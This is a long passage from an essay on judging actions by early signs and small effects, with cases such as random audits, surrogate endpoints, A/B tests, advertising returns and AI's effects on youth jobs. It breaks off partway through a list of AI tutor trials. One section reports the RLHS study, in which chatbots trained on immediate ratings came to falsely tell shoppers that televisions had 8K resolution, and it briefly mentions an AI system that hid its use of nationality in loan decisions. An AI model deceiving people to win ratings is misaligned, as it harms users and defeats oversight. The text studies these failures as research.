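An auditor who can't examine every case can pick a few at random and examine them thoroughly. Nobody knows in advance which cases will be audited, so cheating is risky in every case. The expected penalty for cheating is the chance of an audit, times the chance that the audit finds the cheating, times the fine.

Suppose a training provider can gain $50,000 by deleting its least successful students from the records. The city audits 5% of providers, and an audit finds the deletion 80% of the time. The chance of getting caught is 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%, so the fine must exceed $50,000 ÷ 0.04 = $1.25 million to make cheating unprofitable.

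If the provider has only $400,000, the expected penalty can't rise above 4% × $400,000 = $16,000, whatever fine the law allows. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish escaping detection from being unable to pay, which earlier writers had often treated as one problem. A larger fine makes up for missed cases only while the offender can afford it. Beyond that point, the city has to audit more providers, about 16% of them in this example. With 100 providers and $30,000 per audit, that costs $480,000, compared with $3 million for auditing them all.

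Random audits also show how common cheating is, which audits prompted by complaints can't do. If 14% of providers cheated and audits always detected it, the chance of 20 clean audits in a row would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%, so 20 clean audits are fairly strong evidence that fewer than 14% cheat. Random audits offer much weaker protection against a single disastrous act, which may fall outside the sample or be irreversible by the time an auditor arrives. An AI system also has no money to lose, so any fine has to fall on the firm that runs it.

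In the first year, auditors can verify that a provider ran an honest lottery, taught the promised hours and kept complete records. These checks make the ten-year comparison more trustworthy. But an audit can't show what the provider's graduates will earn in 2036, and it will probably miss the workers whose jobs those graduates took, since those workers don't appear in the provider's files.

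## Whether early signs can stand in for late results

A city that starts a training course in 2026 has to wait until 2036 to measure its graduates' ten-year earnings, but it can count how many of them have jobs in 2028. If people with jobs after two years usually earn more after ten, the city could judge the course by its two-year employment rate, eight years earlier. Statisticians call an early measurement used to predict a late outcome a *surrogate*. If most late results had good surrogates, delay would be a much smaller obstacle to checking than Catalini and colleagues assume.

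### What makes a surrogate valid

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the standard test in 1989. A surrogate is valid if, among people with the same surrogate reading, knowing who received the treatment doesn't help predict the late outcome. For example, two people who applied for the course might have the same job and pay two years later, though only one of them attended. Their job and pay capture the course's full effect on later earnings if both can expect to earn the same after ten years, and any difference in what they can expect is an effect the early measurements missed.

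A surrogate can fail the test if the treatment also affects the outcome in a way the surrogate doesn't capture. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 heart patients, half have frequent extra heartbeats. Without treatment, 8% of that half and 2% of the other half die within a year, for a total of 40 + 10 = 50 deaths. A drug then stops the extra beats in 400 of the 500 patients who had them. Someone judging the drug by heartbeats alone would expect 100 × 8% + 900 × 2% = 26 deaths. But if the drug also damages the heart in another way that kills a further 5% of the 1,000 patients, about 76 will die. The drug cuts the number of patients with extra beats by 80% but raises deaths by about half, even though extra beats did identify the patients at highest risk.

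*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a less obvious failure, in which the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, but a hidden factor affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Determined people, for example, are more likely to have a job after two years and to earn well after ten. Suppose people with a job at two years later earn $6,000 a year more than people without one, but the job causes only $2,000 of that and determination causes the rest. A training course that raises employment by 10 percentage points will appear to add $600 a year per trainee, when it adds only $200.

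Averages can also mislead. A video service might add a feature that leads 90 loyal subscribers to watch ten minutes more a day and ten wavering subscribers to watch thirty minutes less. Average viewing rises by (900 − 300) ÷ 100 = 6 minutes, but more people cancel. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate that normally goes with a better outcome, but the outcome gets worse.

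Early data can't show that a surrogate passes Prentice's test, because the test compares late outcomes. Somebody has to have waited at least once.

### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

Doctors made the first of these mistakes with real patients. A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system and causes extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives.

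The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested this idea. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the patients had suffered a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers first gave them the drugs and kept only those whose extra beats a drug suppressed. They then randomly assigned 755 of these patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. This design guaranteed a good result on the surrogate measure, extra beats, because every patient in the comparison had already responded to a drug.

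NEJM Journal Watch's summary of the final results reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which doctors had hoped to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

The trial's safety board stopped both drugs early, in April 1989. The researchers then tested a third drug in a second trial. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that they had to end this trial early too, because more patients died on the drug even though it suppressed their extra heartbeats.

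Other early signs would have given doctors little warning, because fainting, heart failure and other nonfatal problems were about equally common on the drugs and on placebo. The deaths also looked like those that heart disease causes anyway, so only a comparison group could reveal the harm. The final report still described the mechanism as unknown.

CAST is very strong evidence against one surrogate in one group of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since wrongly applied the result to people with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial never included. This is similar to the mistake of trusting the heartbeat, because it uses a result from one setting in place of an unmeasured result in another.

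### A program that its participants praised

People who run social programs often ask the participants whether they were helped. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study compared such opinions with decades of records.

In the 1930s the physician Richard Clarke Cabot planned a program to prevent delinquency among boys in two Massachusetts cities. Psychologists rated 650 boys on 142 characteristics and matched them into 325 pairs (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, *Cohort Profile*, 2022). A coin toss decided which boy in each pair would join the program. From 1939 to 1945, counselors visited those boys about twice a month, tutored them, took them on trips and advised their families. The other boys received no special services. Wartime shortages forced the organizers to cut the study to 253 pairs in 1942.

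The first two follow-ups found no statistically significant effect on crime. By 1948, 96 boys from the program and 92 from the control group had appeared in court. By 1956, 107 from the program and 95 from the control group had been convicted of a serious crime.

The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men again in the 1970s, when they were in their forties. About two-thirds of the treated men felt the program had helped them, according to NZ Skeptics. McCord's assistant Richard Parente recalled in Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts* that some said they would have gone to prison without their counselors. But McCord (1978) reported in *A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects* that the treated men had done worse than the control group on measures of crime, death, disease, occupational status and job satisfaction. She was so surprised that she redid the analysis from scratch.

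The men could not make this comparison themselves. The best evidence of how a man's life would have gone without the program was the life of the boy he had been matched with, whom he had probably never met.

How much harm the program did is less certain than accounts usually suggest. McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, which makes it more likely that some differences arose by chance. The higher rate of repeat offending applied only to men who had committed at least one crime. One reanalysis of the original records found that the control boys had started out slightly better off on 19 of 20 characteristics.

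Welsh, Zane and colleagues followed the men for 72 years after the program ended, and 446 of the 506 had died by then (*Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, 2019). Among the 235 pairs in which they could trace both men, 220 men from the program and 210 from the control group had died, a ratio of 1.05 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.11. The interval is consistent with no difference or a small harm. They also found no significant difference in deaths before age 40.

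McCord later suspected that the summer camps some of the boys attended had done harm, because boys already in trouble could have encouraged one another to misbehave there. That is plausible, but counselors chose who went, and they may have chosen boys who were heading for trouble anyway.

Even if the harm was partly or wholly due to chance, none of the follow-ups found that the program had prevented crime. Praise from two-thirds of the participants was therefore a poor sign that it had worked.

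### Combining several early measurements

A single early measurement may miss much of a program's effect, so economists have tried combining several. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed the best-known method in *The surrogate index*, which first circulated in 2019 and appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

The method needs two sets of data. The first is historical and covers people whose early and late results are both known. The economists use it to work out a formula that predicts the late result from the early ones. The second comes from a new experiment in which only the early results are known so far. The economists apply the formula to everyone in the experiment, and each person's predicted late result is their surrogate index. The estimated long-run effect is the treated group's average index minus the control group's.

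For the training scheme, the formula might predict that someone's earnings after ten years will be $20,000, plus 45 cents for every dollar earned in year two, plus $6,000 if the person had a job that year. Say the trainees earned $2,000 more in year two than the applicants who lost the lottery, and 70% of the trainees had jobs, compared with 60% of the other applicants. The estimated ten-year effect is then 0.45 × $2,000 + 0.10 × $6,000 = $1,500 a year. If the formula is right, the city can learn the ten-year effect in 2028 instead of waiting until 2036.

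*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind the method. First, the treated and control groups in the experiment must be comparable, which a lottery can ensure. Second, the early measurements must together pass Prentice's test. This is more believable when researchers include more measurements. Third, early results must predict late ones in the experiment the same way they did in the historical data. A lottery can't ensure this, because employers may reward different things in the decade after 2026 than they did in the decade before.

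Athey and colleagues tested the index on nine years of results from GAIN, a California program that trained welfare recipients and helped them find work. With employment rates from only the first year and a half, they could have estimated the program's effect on average employment over all nine years. The estimate would also have been more precise than one made directly from the nine years of data, with a standard error 35% smaller, because the index leaves out later ups and downs in employment that have nothing to do with the program.

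This is the most encouraging result for a city with a training scheme, since it concerns the same kind of program and almost as long a wait. The test was fairly easy, because the economists used employment to predict employment, and one-sixth of the nine-year average was already known when the prediction would have been made. Predicting whether trainees' lives had improved would be harder.

Measuring the wrong thing early can hide a program's success as well as its failure. Fast Track is a program for children at risk of behavior problems, and *Fast Track Intervention Effects and Mechanisms of Action Through Established Adulthood* (2025) follows its benefits up to age 31. Children whose social skills improved had fewer problems with crime and drugs as adults and were more likely to work full-time. But the researchers found no significant benefit through academic skills, so an official who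 checked only school results could have missed how the program worked. Gray-Lobe and colleagues studied preschool places assigned at random. Children who got a place went further in education as adults, although their elementary school test scores were no better than those of other children.

### Two hundred tests at Netflix

Online companies can test surrogates far more often than governments can. They run thousands of experiments, showing different versions of a product to randomly chosen users, and see the late result within months.

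In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) re-examined 200 A/B tests at Netflix that compared 1,098 versions in all. They used the first 14 days of data to predict each version's effect on day 63, then compared the prediction with the measured effect. Their surrogates were early measurements of the same quantity they wanted to predict, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a collection of lessons from industry, calls autosurrogates. In the simplest kind, an analyst multiplies the early effect by a conversion factor. If effects have usually halved between the second week and the ninth, the factor is 0.5.

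The surrogate and the direct measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That agreement means less if most versions make no detectable difference. If only 50 of 1,000 versions were real improvements, a method that never detected any improvement would still be right 95% of the time. A stricter test is how many of the versions that deserved a launch, judged by their day-63 results, the surrogate would have picked out. Zhang and colleagues give two figures for this, 79% and 65%. A company relying on the surrogate would have missed between about a fifth and a third of its successes, though deciding seven weeks sooner may be worth that loss.

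Netflix has also used finished experiments to choose better proxies. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how analysts took 123 past tests, built a new proxy from several early measurements, and estimated how much the company would have gained by using it to decide what to launch. The new proxy did better than the existing one, and Netflix adopted it. The analysts picked past tests that resembled the ones they expected to run next, such as improvements to recommendations, so they would have had less reason to trust the proxy for a completely new kind of product.

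A city could follow the same procedure only if it had dozens of finished ten-year experiments on similar courses. Few cities have even one.

### Choosing actions by an early measurement

An early measurement can be accurate enough to evaluate an action and still be a bad guide for choosing one. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares the two uses in a business that was deciding which customers to target to raise its revenue over 18 months. After the first month, estimates of the treatment's effect based on a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on the actual 18-month revenue. But choosing customers to maximize revenue over the first one to six months did not produce detectably better results than what the company was already doing. A discount, for example, lowers a customer's first payments but may keep that customer from leaving a year later, so someone who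 maximizes early revenue will give too few discounts.

AI developers face this problem when they train models on human ratings. People usually rate advice right after reading it, so the rating depends on what they expect to happen if they follow it. An AI system can raise its rating by giving better advice or by making people more optimistic about its advice.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested which of these happens. They trained chatbots to help shoppers choose among three products. The chatbot could see a table of prices and features, but the shopper had to ask about them. The researchers scored each purchase by its true value to the shopper. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest suitable product's price divided by the price paid, so a shopper who paid $1,000 for a suitable television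 when the cheapest suitable one cost $800 would score 0.8.

A larger language model played the shoppers and rated the chatbots during training. When it rated them right after the conversation, the ratings kept rising while the true value of the purchases fell below zero, so shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, a shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three televisions had it, but the trained chatbot claimed that two did.

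Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) changes only the timing of the rating. A model simulates what happens after the purchase, such as the buyer discovering that the television lacks 8K, before the evaluator gives a rating. With this training, ratings and true value rose together.

They also tried both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who rated the advice once before and once after learning whether their purchase met their needs:

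| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Judged by immediate ratings alone, the two chatbots were about equally good. But for the chatbot trained on those ratings, people's immediate satisfaction was not significantly correlated with how well they had actually done, while for the other chatbot it was. Training on immediate ratings had apparently destroyed the correlation that made them a useful surrogate, as Goodhart's law would predict.

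Simulated consequences can help even when the simulation is partly wrong. The simulation does not depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. But the simulator's predictions have to be roughly right. In the shopping task, it could use a table to check whether a television had 8K resolution. No such table exists for a training course, and if the simulator wrongly predicted that any course ending in a certificate would raise earnings, an AI planner would learn to recommend certificates. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex processes with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

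The RLHS result is compatible with the MONA experiment on loan decisions, where basing approval on later results brought back the hidden use of nationality. In the loan experiment, the AI system's first step could change the later result on which its approval depended. In RLHS, the chatbot's exaggerations can change the shopper's expectations but not whether the television has 8K. Judging by consequences is therefore safer when the system being judged can't manipulate the evidence about them.

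### More code, but little more software in use

An early measurement can also lose its meaning even when nobody is trying to raise it. Programmers record their work in *commits*, bundles of related changes to a program's code. Before AI could write code, a team that made more commits was probably getting more done, and managers could count the commits long before they knew whether anybody would use the product.

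Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured what happened when more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub adopted AI tools. They compared each developer with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because by the time of adoption many developers who appeared not to use AI were probably using it privately. The study was not randomized, but adopters and their matches had followed similar trends before adoption, and the economists checked their method on coding tools that do not use AI.

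Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code as before. Their commits rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and their releases (finished versions for users) by 30%. A manager who knew from experience that 100 commits usually led to one release would have predicted 2.8 releases from 280 commits, but got 1.3.

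Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. The size of the effect is easiest to see in a simplified case with a single stage, in which code and review matter equally and both start at 1:

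Output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles and review stays the same, output rises by 21%. With unlimited code, it rises by only 26%.

The economists also looked at four places where people get software: Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store and the download site SourceForge. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, quickly in some places and barely on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, had not risen in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps did not attract even a modest audience.

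These figures do not show that the additional code was useless. The study left out software that companies write for themselves and measured quality only indirectly. The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them, and the data do not show which. Three months of downloads is also a surrogate for whether an app will prove useful. Still, AI made one step of the work much easier, and the measurements closest to that step rose the most, so measuring AI's effects by its most visible output can clearly mislead.

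### When early signs are enough

Early signs worked best at Netflix, where analysts used an early reading of a quantity to predict its value seven weeks later, and could check the method against hundreds of finished experiments. The GAIN result suggests that the approach can work over nine years too, at least for employment. The approach failed badly in CAST, where doctors had a plausible account of how extra heartbeats could kill but did not know what else the drugs did to the heart. People need to understand a treatment's other effects, as well as the one they are measuring, before they can trust a surrogate because of its mechanism.

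Past cases can partly make up for this ignorance. If twenty earlier courses raised two-year employment and nearly all raised ten-year earnings, a city can expect the next similar course to do the same without knowing exactly why. It has less reason to expect this of a course that an AI system designed to be unlike any of the twenty, although new designs are one of the main things people hope to get from AI.

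The city should also ask who would gain from raising the surrogate without improving the late result. Suppose it starts paying training providers according to the surrogate index, which adds $6,000 for each graduate who has a job in year two. A provider could arrange short-term jobs that year for an additional 20% of its graduates. The index would rise by 0.20 × $6,000 = $1,200 per graduate even if none of those jobs improved the graduates' long-term results. The formula would be wrong because the city had derived it from people whose jobs nobody had arranged to raise the index.

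Drug companies may have had a similar incentive before CAST. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses Holman's argument that the industry's financial interests severely biased the evidence for these drugs. A company can sell a drug by showing that it corrects irregular heartbeats, while a trial that measures deaths costs more and might end the sales.

A city can reduce the incentive by using the index only to decide which courses to study further and paying providers a fixed fee. It can also keep following some groups for the full ten years to check whether the formula still holds. Ten-year results for the first group trained under the new payment rules would arrive in 2036, and until then the city would be relying on a formula that predates those rules.

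## Whether small effects spread over many people can be detected

An effect can appear quickly and still be too small to detect. A *diffuse effect* is small for each person but affects so many people that its total may be large. In the earlier example, a pollutant caused one extra case of disease per 1,000 people, and a trial of 1,000 people was too small to detect the increase. Statisticians can calculate how many people a trial would need.

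### How many people a trial needs

Suppose researchers randomly divide people into two groups of n, treat one group, and compare the groups' average results. The averages will differ a little even if the treatment does nothing, because people differ. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much individual results vary, and its square, σ², is the variance. The average of n results has a variance of σ²/n, so the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2σ²/n. Its square root, σ√(2/n), is the standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance.

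Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone produces one that large only 5% of the time. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all trials would miss it, since chance lowers the estimate as often as it raises it. For 80% of trials to detect the effect, it must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting the effect, δ, equal to 2.8 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives:

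n = 2 × 2.8² × σ² ÷ δ² ≈ 16 × σ² ÷ δ²

Each group therefore needs about 16 times the variance divided by the squared effect. An effect one-tenth the size needs a hundred times as many people. The last column of this table assumes, for illustration, that the standard deviation of yearly earnings is $30,000:

| Effect in standard deviations | People needed in each group | Effect on yearly earnings |
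|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | $15,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | $3,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | $1,500 |
| 0.01 | 160,000 | $300 |

The city's training course raised earnings by $1,500 a year, and a study would need 6,400 people in each group to detect that effect reliably. With only 1,000 trainees and 1,000 applicants who lost the lottery, the standard error would be about $1,340, and the city would have about a one-in-five chance of detecting the effect. An estimate would have to reach about $2,630 to be significant, so the city would overstate any benefit it detected by at least 75%.

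Researchers need fewer people if they can explain some of the variation beforehand. If past earnings account for half the variance in later earnings, adjusting for them halves the number of people needed. But cutting the number from 160,000 to 1,600 this way would require data that accounted for 99% of the variance.

A company can test many small changes together. Suppose it makes 100 changes to an app, each of which lowers users' well-being by 0.01 standard deviations, and the effects add up. Testing one change would take 320,000 users. Testing all 100 together would take about 32, half with every change and half with none, because the total effect is a full standard deviation. The company would then know that the changes did harm, but not which ones. If a few of the changes were good, they could offset the harm from the others, and the test might miss it.

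### Small for each person, large for a nation

An effect that is small for each person is hard to detect, even when its total across a population makes it valuable to find. If a pollutant's effect on disease is about 0.01 standard deviations, a trial would need about 166,000 people in each group to detect it, even if running one were ethical. Yet in a country where 300 million people breathed the pollutant, it would cause 300,000 extra cases. Likewise, a policy that raised 50 million workers' earnings by $300 a year would be worth $15 billion a year.

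Large online companies can run trials of that size cheaply, but a city that spent $5,000 per trainee would pay $800 million to train 160,000 people.

A huge sample doesn't help if the groups were different to begin with. Suppose people who volunteer for a course would have earned $300 a year more than other people anyway. A study that compared volunteers with everyone else in a sample of ten million would measure that $300 precisely, but it would look like an effect of the course. Researchers can often ignore a bias of 0.01 standard deviations when the effect they are looking for is large, but not when the effect is as small as the bias.

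### When no comparison group is left

A trial also needs people whom the action does not affect. A change in a national tax or interest rate reaches everyone at once, and so does a redesign that a social network shows to all its users. Researchers can compare a country before and after a tax change, but many other things change over the same period. They can also compare it with other countries, but there are few of those and they differ in many ways. Measuring more people in the same country doesn't solve the problem, because the tax change affects them too.

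A trial with many people may still include few independent comparisons. Suppose a government tries a policy in 16 cities and compares 10,000 people in each with 10,000 people in each of 16 similar cities. Each group then has 160,000 people, which would be enough to detect an effect of 0.01 standard deviations if their outcomes were independent. But people in the same city share employers, schools and housing costs. If differences between cities account for 1% of the variance, each group provides only as much information as 160,000 ÷ (1 + 9,999 × 0.01), or about 1,600, independent people. The government could then detect only effects of about 0.1 standard deviations or more, and would need more cities to detect much smaller ones.

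An action can also affect the comparison group. Suppose 100 people who took a training course and 100 other applicants compete for 100 local jobs. Without the course, 50 people in each group would find work, but with it, 60 trainees and 40 of the others do. A trial comparing the two groups would show a gain of 20 percentage points, although the course added no jobs.

Governments can sometimes avoid these problems by introducing a policy first in regions chosen by lottery. This only works if the other regions wait long enough for the effect to appear, and if workers and firms don't spread the effect to them in the meantime.

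### Twenty-five advertising experiments

Online advertising avoids these complications because a company can randomly choose who sees an advertisement and measure the result in dollars from its sales records. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analyzes 25 large experiments with major American retailers and brokerages. The advertising cost $2.8 million in total, and most of the experiments reached millions of customers.

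The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. Even an interval of 100 points could run from a loss of 40% to a gain of 60%, and a company could not use it to decide whether to cancel the campaign or expand it.

The intervals were so wide because customers' spending varies by much more than an advertisement costs. Lewis and Rao found that the standard deviation of individual sales was commonly ten times the average. Suppose customers spend an average of $10 during a campaign, with a standard deviation of $100. The advertising costs 20 cents per customer, and the retailer keeps half of any extra sales as profit. The campaign breaks even if it raises sales by 40 cents per customer and earns a 50% return if it raises them by 60 cents. To tell those results apart, the retailer has to detect a difference of 20 cents, or 0.002 standard deviations,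 which takes 16 ÷ 0.002² = 4 million people in each group. With one million in each group, the confidence interval for the return would be about 140 percentage points wide.

Advertising is a clear case of an action that is easy to take and hard to evaluate. A campaign can be profitable even when its effect is tiny compared with the ordinary swings in sales, as Lewis and Rao (2013) pointed out in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, an earlier draft of the study. Delay and disagreement about goals can't explain the difficulty, since the companies wanted profit and could count their sales.

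Pooling the results of 25 similar campaigns would make the interval for the average campaign about five times narrower. A company could then learn whether such campaigns usually pay, though it would still be unsure about any particular one. But in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, Lewis, Rao and Reiley identify some questions about advertising that they believe no amount of data could answer.

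Companies can at least afford mistakes in advertising. A company that keeps a useless campaign loses roughly what it paid for it, and a company that is unsure whether its ads work can advertise less.

### Rossi's iron law

Evaluators of social programs have long reported disappointing results. Around 1972 the sociologist Peter Rossi proposed an "iron law" that the expected effect found by any evaluation of a large social program is zero. A companion "stainless steel law" held that the better designed an evaluation is, the more likely it is to find no effect. The laws became well known largely because the US senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan kept quoting them to officials.

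Thirty years later, Rossi (2003), in *The “Iron Law of Evaluation” Reconsidered*, withdrew the laws, writing that they "cannot be taken seriously as originally stated". He had based them on an impression from reading many evaluations, not on a systematic count. By 2003, quite a few well-conducted evaluations had found worthwhile effects, though Rossi still believed that most evaluations found small effects or none.

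Later reviewers mostly agree with this milder version. Brown's *2020 Rossi Award Lecture* (2023) calls the original law somewhat overstated but essentially right, because failures far outnumber successes and the benefits evaluators find are rarely large. Vital City's *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail* states more bluntly that rigorous evaluations almost always fail to find meaningful effects.

A trial may find no significant effect because the program doesn't work or because the trial was too small to detect the effect. Suppose 100 programs all work, each by 0.05 standard deviations, and evaluators test each one with 500 people per group. Only about 12 of the trials would find a statistically significant benefit, and someone counting the results would wrongly report the other 88 programs as failures.

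The 12 successes would mislead people too. An estimate has to reach about 0.12 standard deviations to be significant in a trial of that size, so all 12 estimates would be at least twice the true effect. Straight Talk on Evidence, a website whose reviewers have read thousands of evaluations, calls for new trials to confirm large effects before anyone relies on them.

Rossi thought small, poorly funded evaluations were the norm. A few elite research firms did good work, but local agencies and small firms carried out most evaluations, often only because a funder demanded them. Their evaluations usually had weak designs and included too few people. Rossi concluded that most evaluations that claimed to measure a program's effect were not credible, so people did not know whether programs in many fields were worth anything. Rossi advised against requiring such evaluations from organizations that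 couldn't afford to do them well, and recommended having them monitor how they ran their programs instead.

Both sides of the argument about checking can use this history. Rossi blamed the failures mainly on how hard it is to design a program that works, since designers misunderstood the problem, chose the wrong remedy or carried it out badly. That supports the view that producing good results is hard. But if most evaluations are not credible, then checking social programs is also hard, and well-funded trials are an exception. Designing a program that works may well be harder than evaluating one, but launching a program without knowing whether it works is much easier than either, so the comparison also depends on what counts as producing.

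### AI and young people's jobs

Economists who study whether AI is reducing employment among young people face most of these difficulties at once. AI became available everywhere within a short time, so they have no country without it to use as a comparison. As Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains, several prominent studies instead compare occupations by their *exposure* to AI, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do or assist with.

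Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, updated the 2025 study that Catalini and colleagues cited, using payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, while employment in the other three grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10). Older workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses.

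*Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, also found that young people in exposed occupations in France had fared worse. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that by March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The larger drop amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year. But firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from other firms in their total number of employees.

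A Statistics Canada study reached a more skeptical conclusion, finding little evidence that AI is to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a general slowdown and an additional effect of AI can happen together. The French figures are consistent with both, since hiring fell in the least exposed occupations and fell much further in the most exposed ones.

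The studies also count different things. Hiring can fall sharply while employment barely changes if fewer workers also leave, as happened in exposed jobs in France. Contract endings among people aged 21 to 29 fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed. For example, a group of firms might have 1,000 young employees, with 200 joining and 200 leaving each year. If hires fall by 28%, to 144, and departures fall by 23%, to 154, the number of young employees falls by only ten a year. One economist could correctly report a 28% fall in hiring and another a 1% fall in employment, though the hiring figure matters more to a graduate looking for a job.

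The American 19% is a gap in employment between two groups of occupations, so it doesn't show how many jobs AI has removed. Suppose 1,000 young people work, half in exposed occupations, and AI leads 50 of that half to take less exposed jobs instead. Employment is then 450 in the exposed occupations and 550 in the others, a gap of 18%, although nobody is out of work. In the payroll data, total employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%, but employment in older age groups grew over the same period.

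The estimated effect also depends on what economists adjust for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. When they adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference fell to about 9 points. The smaller figure is the better estimate if something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, hurt educated young workers. But if AI is especially good at the work that colleges teach people to do, as it may be, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. Economists can't tell from the payroll data which explanation is right.

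Estimates differed between data sources even for the same country and years. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a confidence interval that included zero. The two sources' figures were close for professional, information and financial services and furthest apart for education, health and public administration, where a change in how the Census Bureau weighted the survey may explain some of the difference. Another official survey, the monthly Current Population Survey, included too few young people in each occupation for a clear result.

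Many occupations exposed to AI can also be done from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that this makes it premature to blame AI, since remote work may have discouraged firms from hiring juniors. They used records of 243 million hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In the payroll data, though, adjusting for remote work only reduced the difference from 18 points to 15. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the two studies disagree because they use different data, and perhaps because one measures seniority by job role and the other by age. The question remains unsettled despite hundreds of millions of records, because AI and remote work reached the same occupations within a few years of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate.

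The pandemic also complicates the comparison. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. Roughly 13 of those 30 points only reversed the earlier gain, so other causes account for about 17.

Some evidence does point to AI. The gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Young workers' employment also fell most in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and did not show the same pattern where people mainly use it to assist their own work. AI seems likely to explain part of the gap, but the economists call their results descriptive and make no claim about how much of it AI caused.

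Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can be misleading, because firms choose whether to adopt it. A firm that is growing quickly may have more money to spend on AI, and its hiring would hide any jobs that AI replaced. Firms that don't yet use AI may also stop hiring because they expect to use it later, or lose business to competitors that already do. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (French Treasury, DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment in France, because too little time has passed and few firms have adopted it widely.

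### What trials of AI tutors can settle

Research on AI in education rarely produces evidence of cause and effect. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, 2026) reports on a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, of which only 52, about 3%, could test whether AI had caused a change in learning. In those studies, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

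Randomized trials can still answer some questions clearly, and researchers reported three on AI tutors in 2026:

- **Sierra Leone:** Google DeepMind (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, found that eight weeks of lessons in which teachers used its Gemini tutor raised math scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That is more than a year of typical progress, and stronger students gained most.
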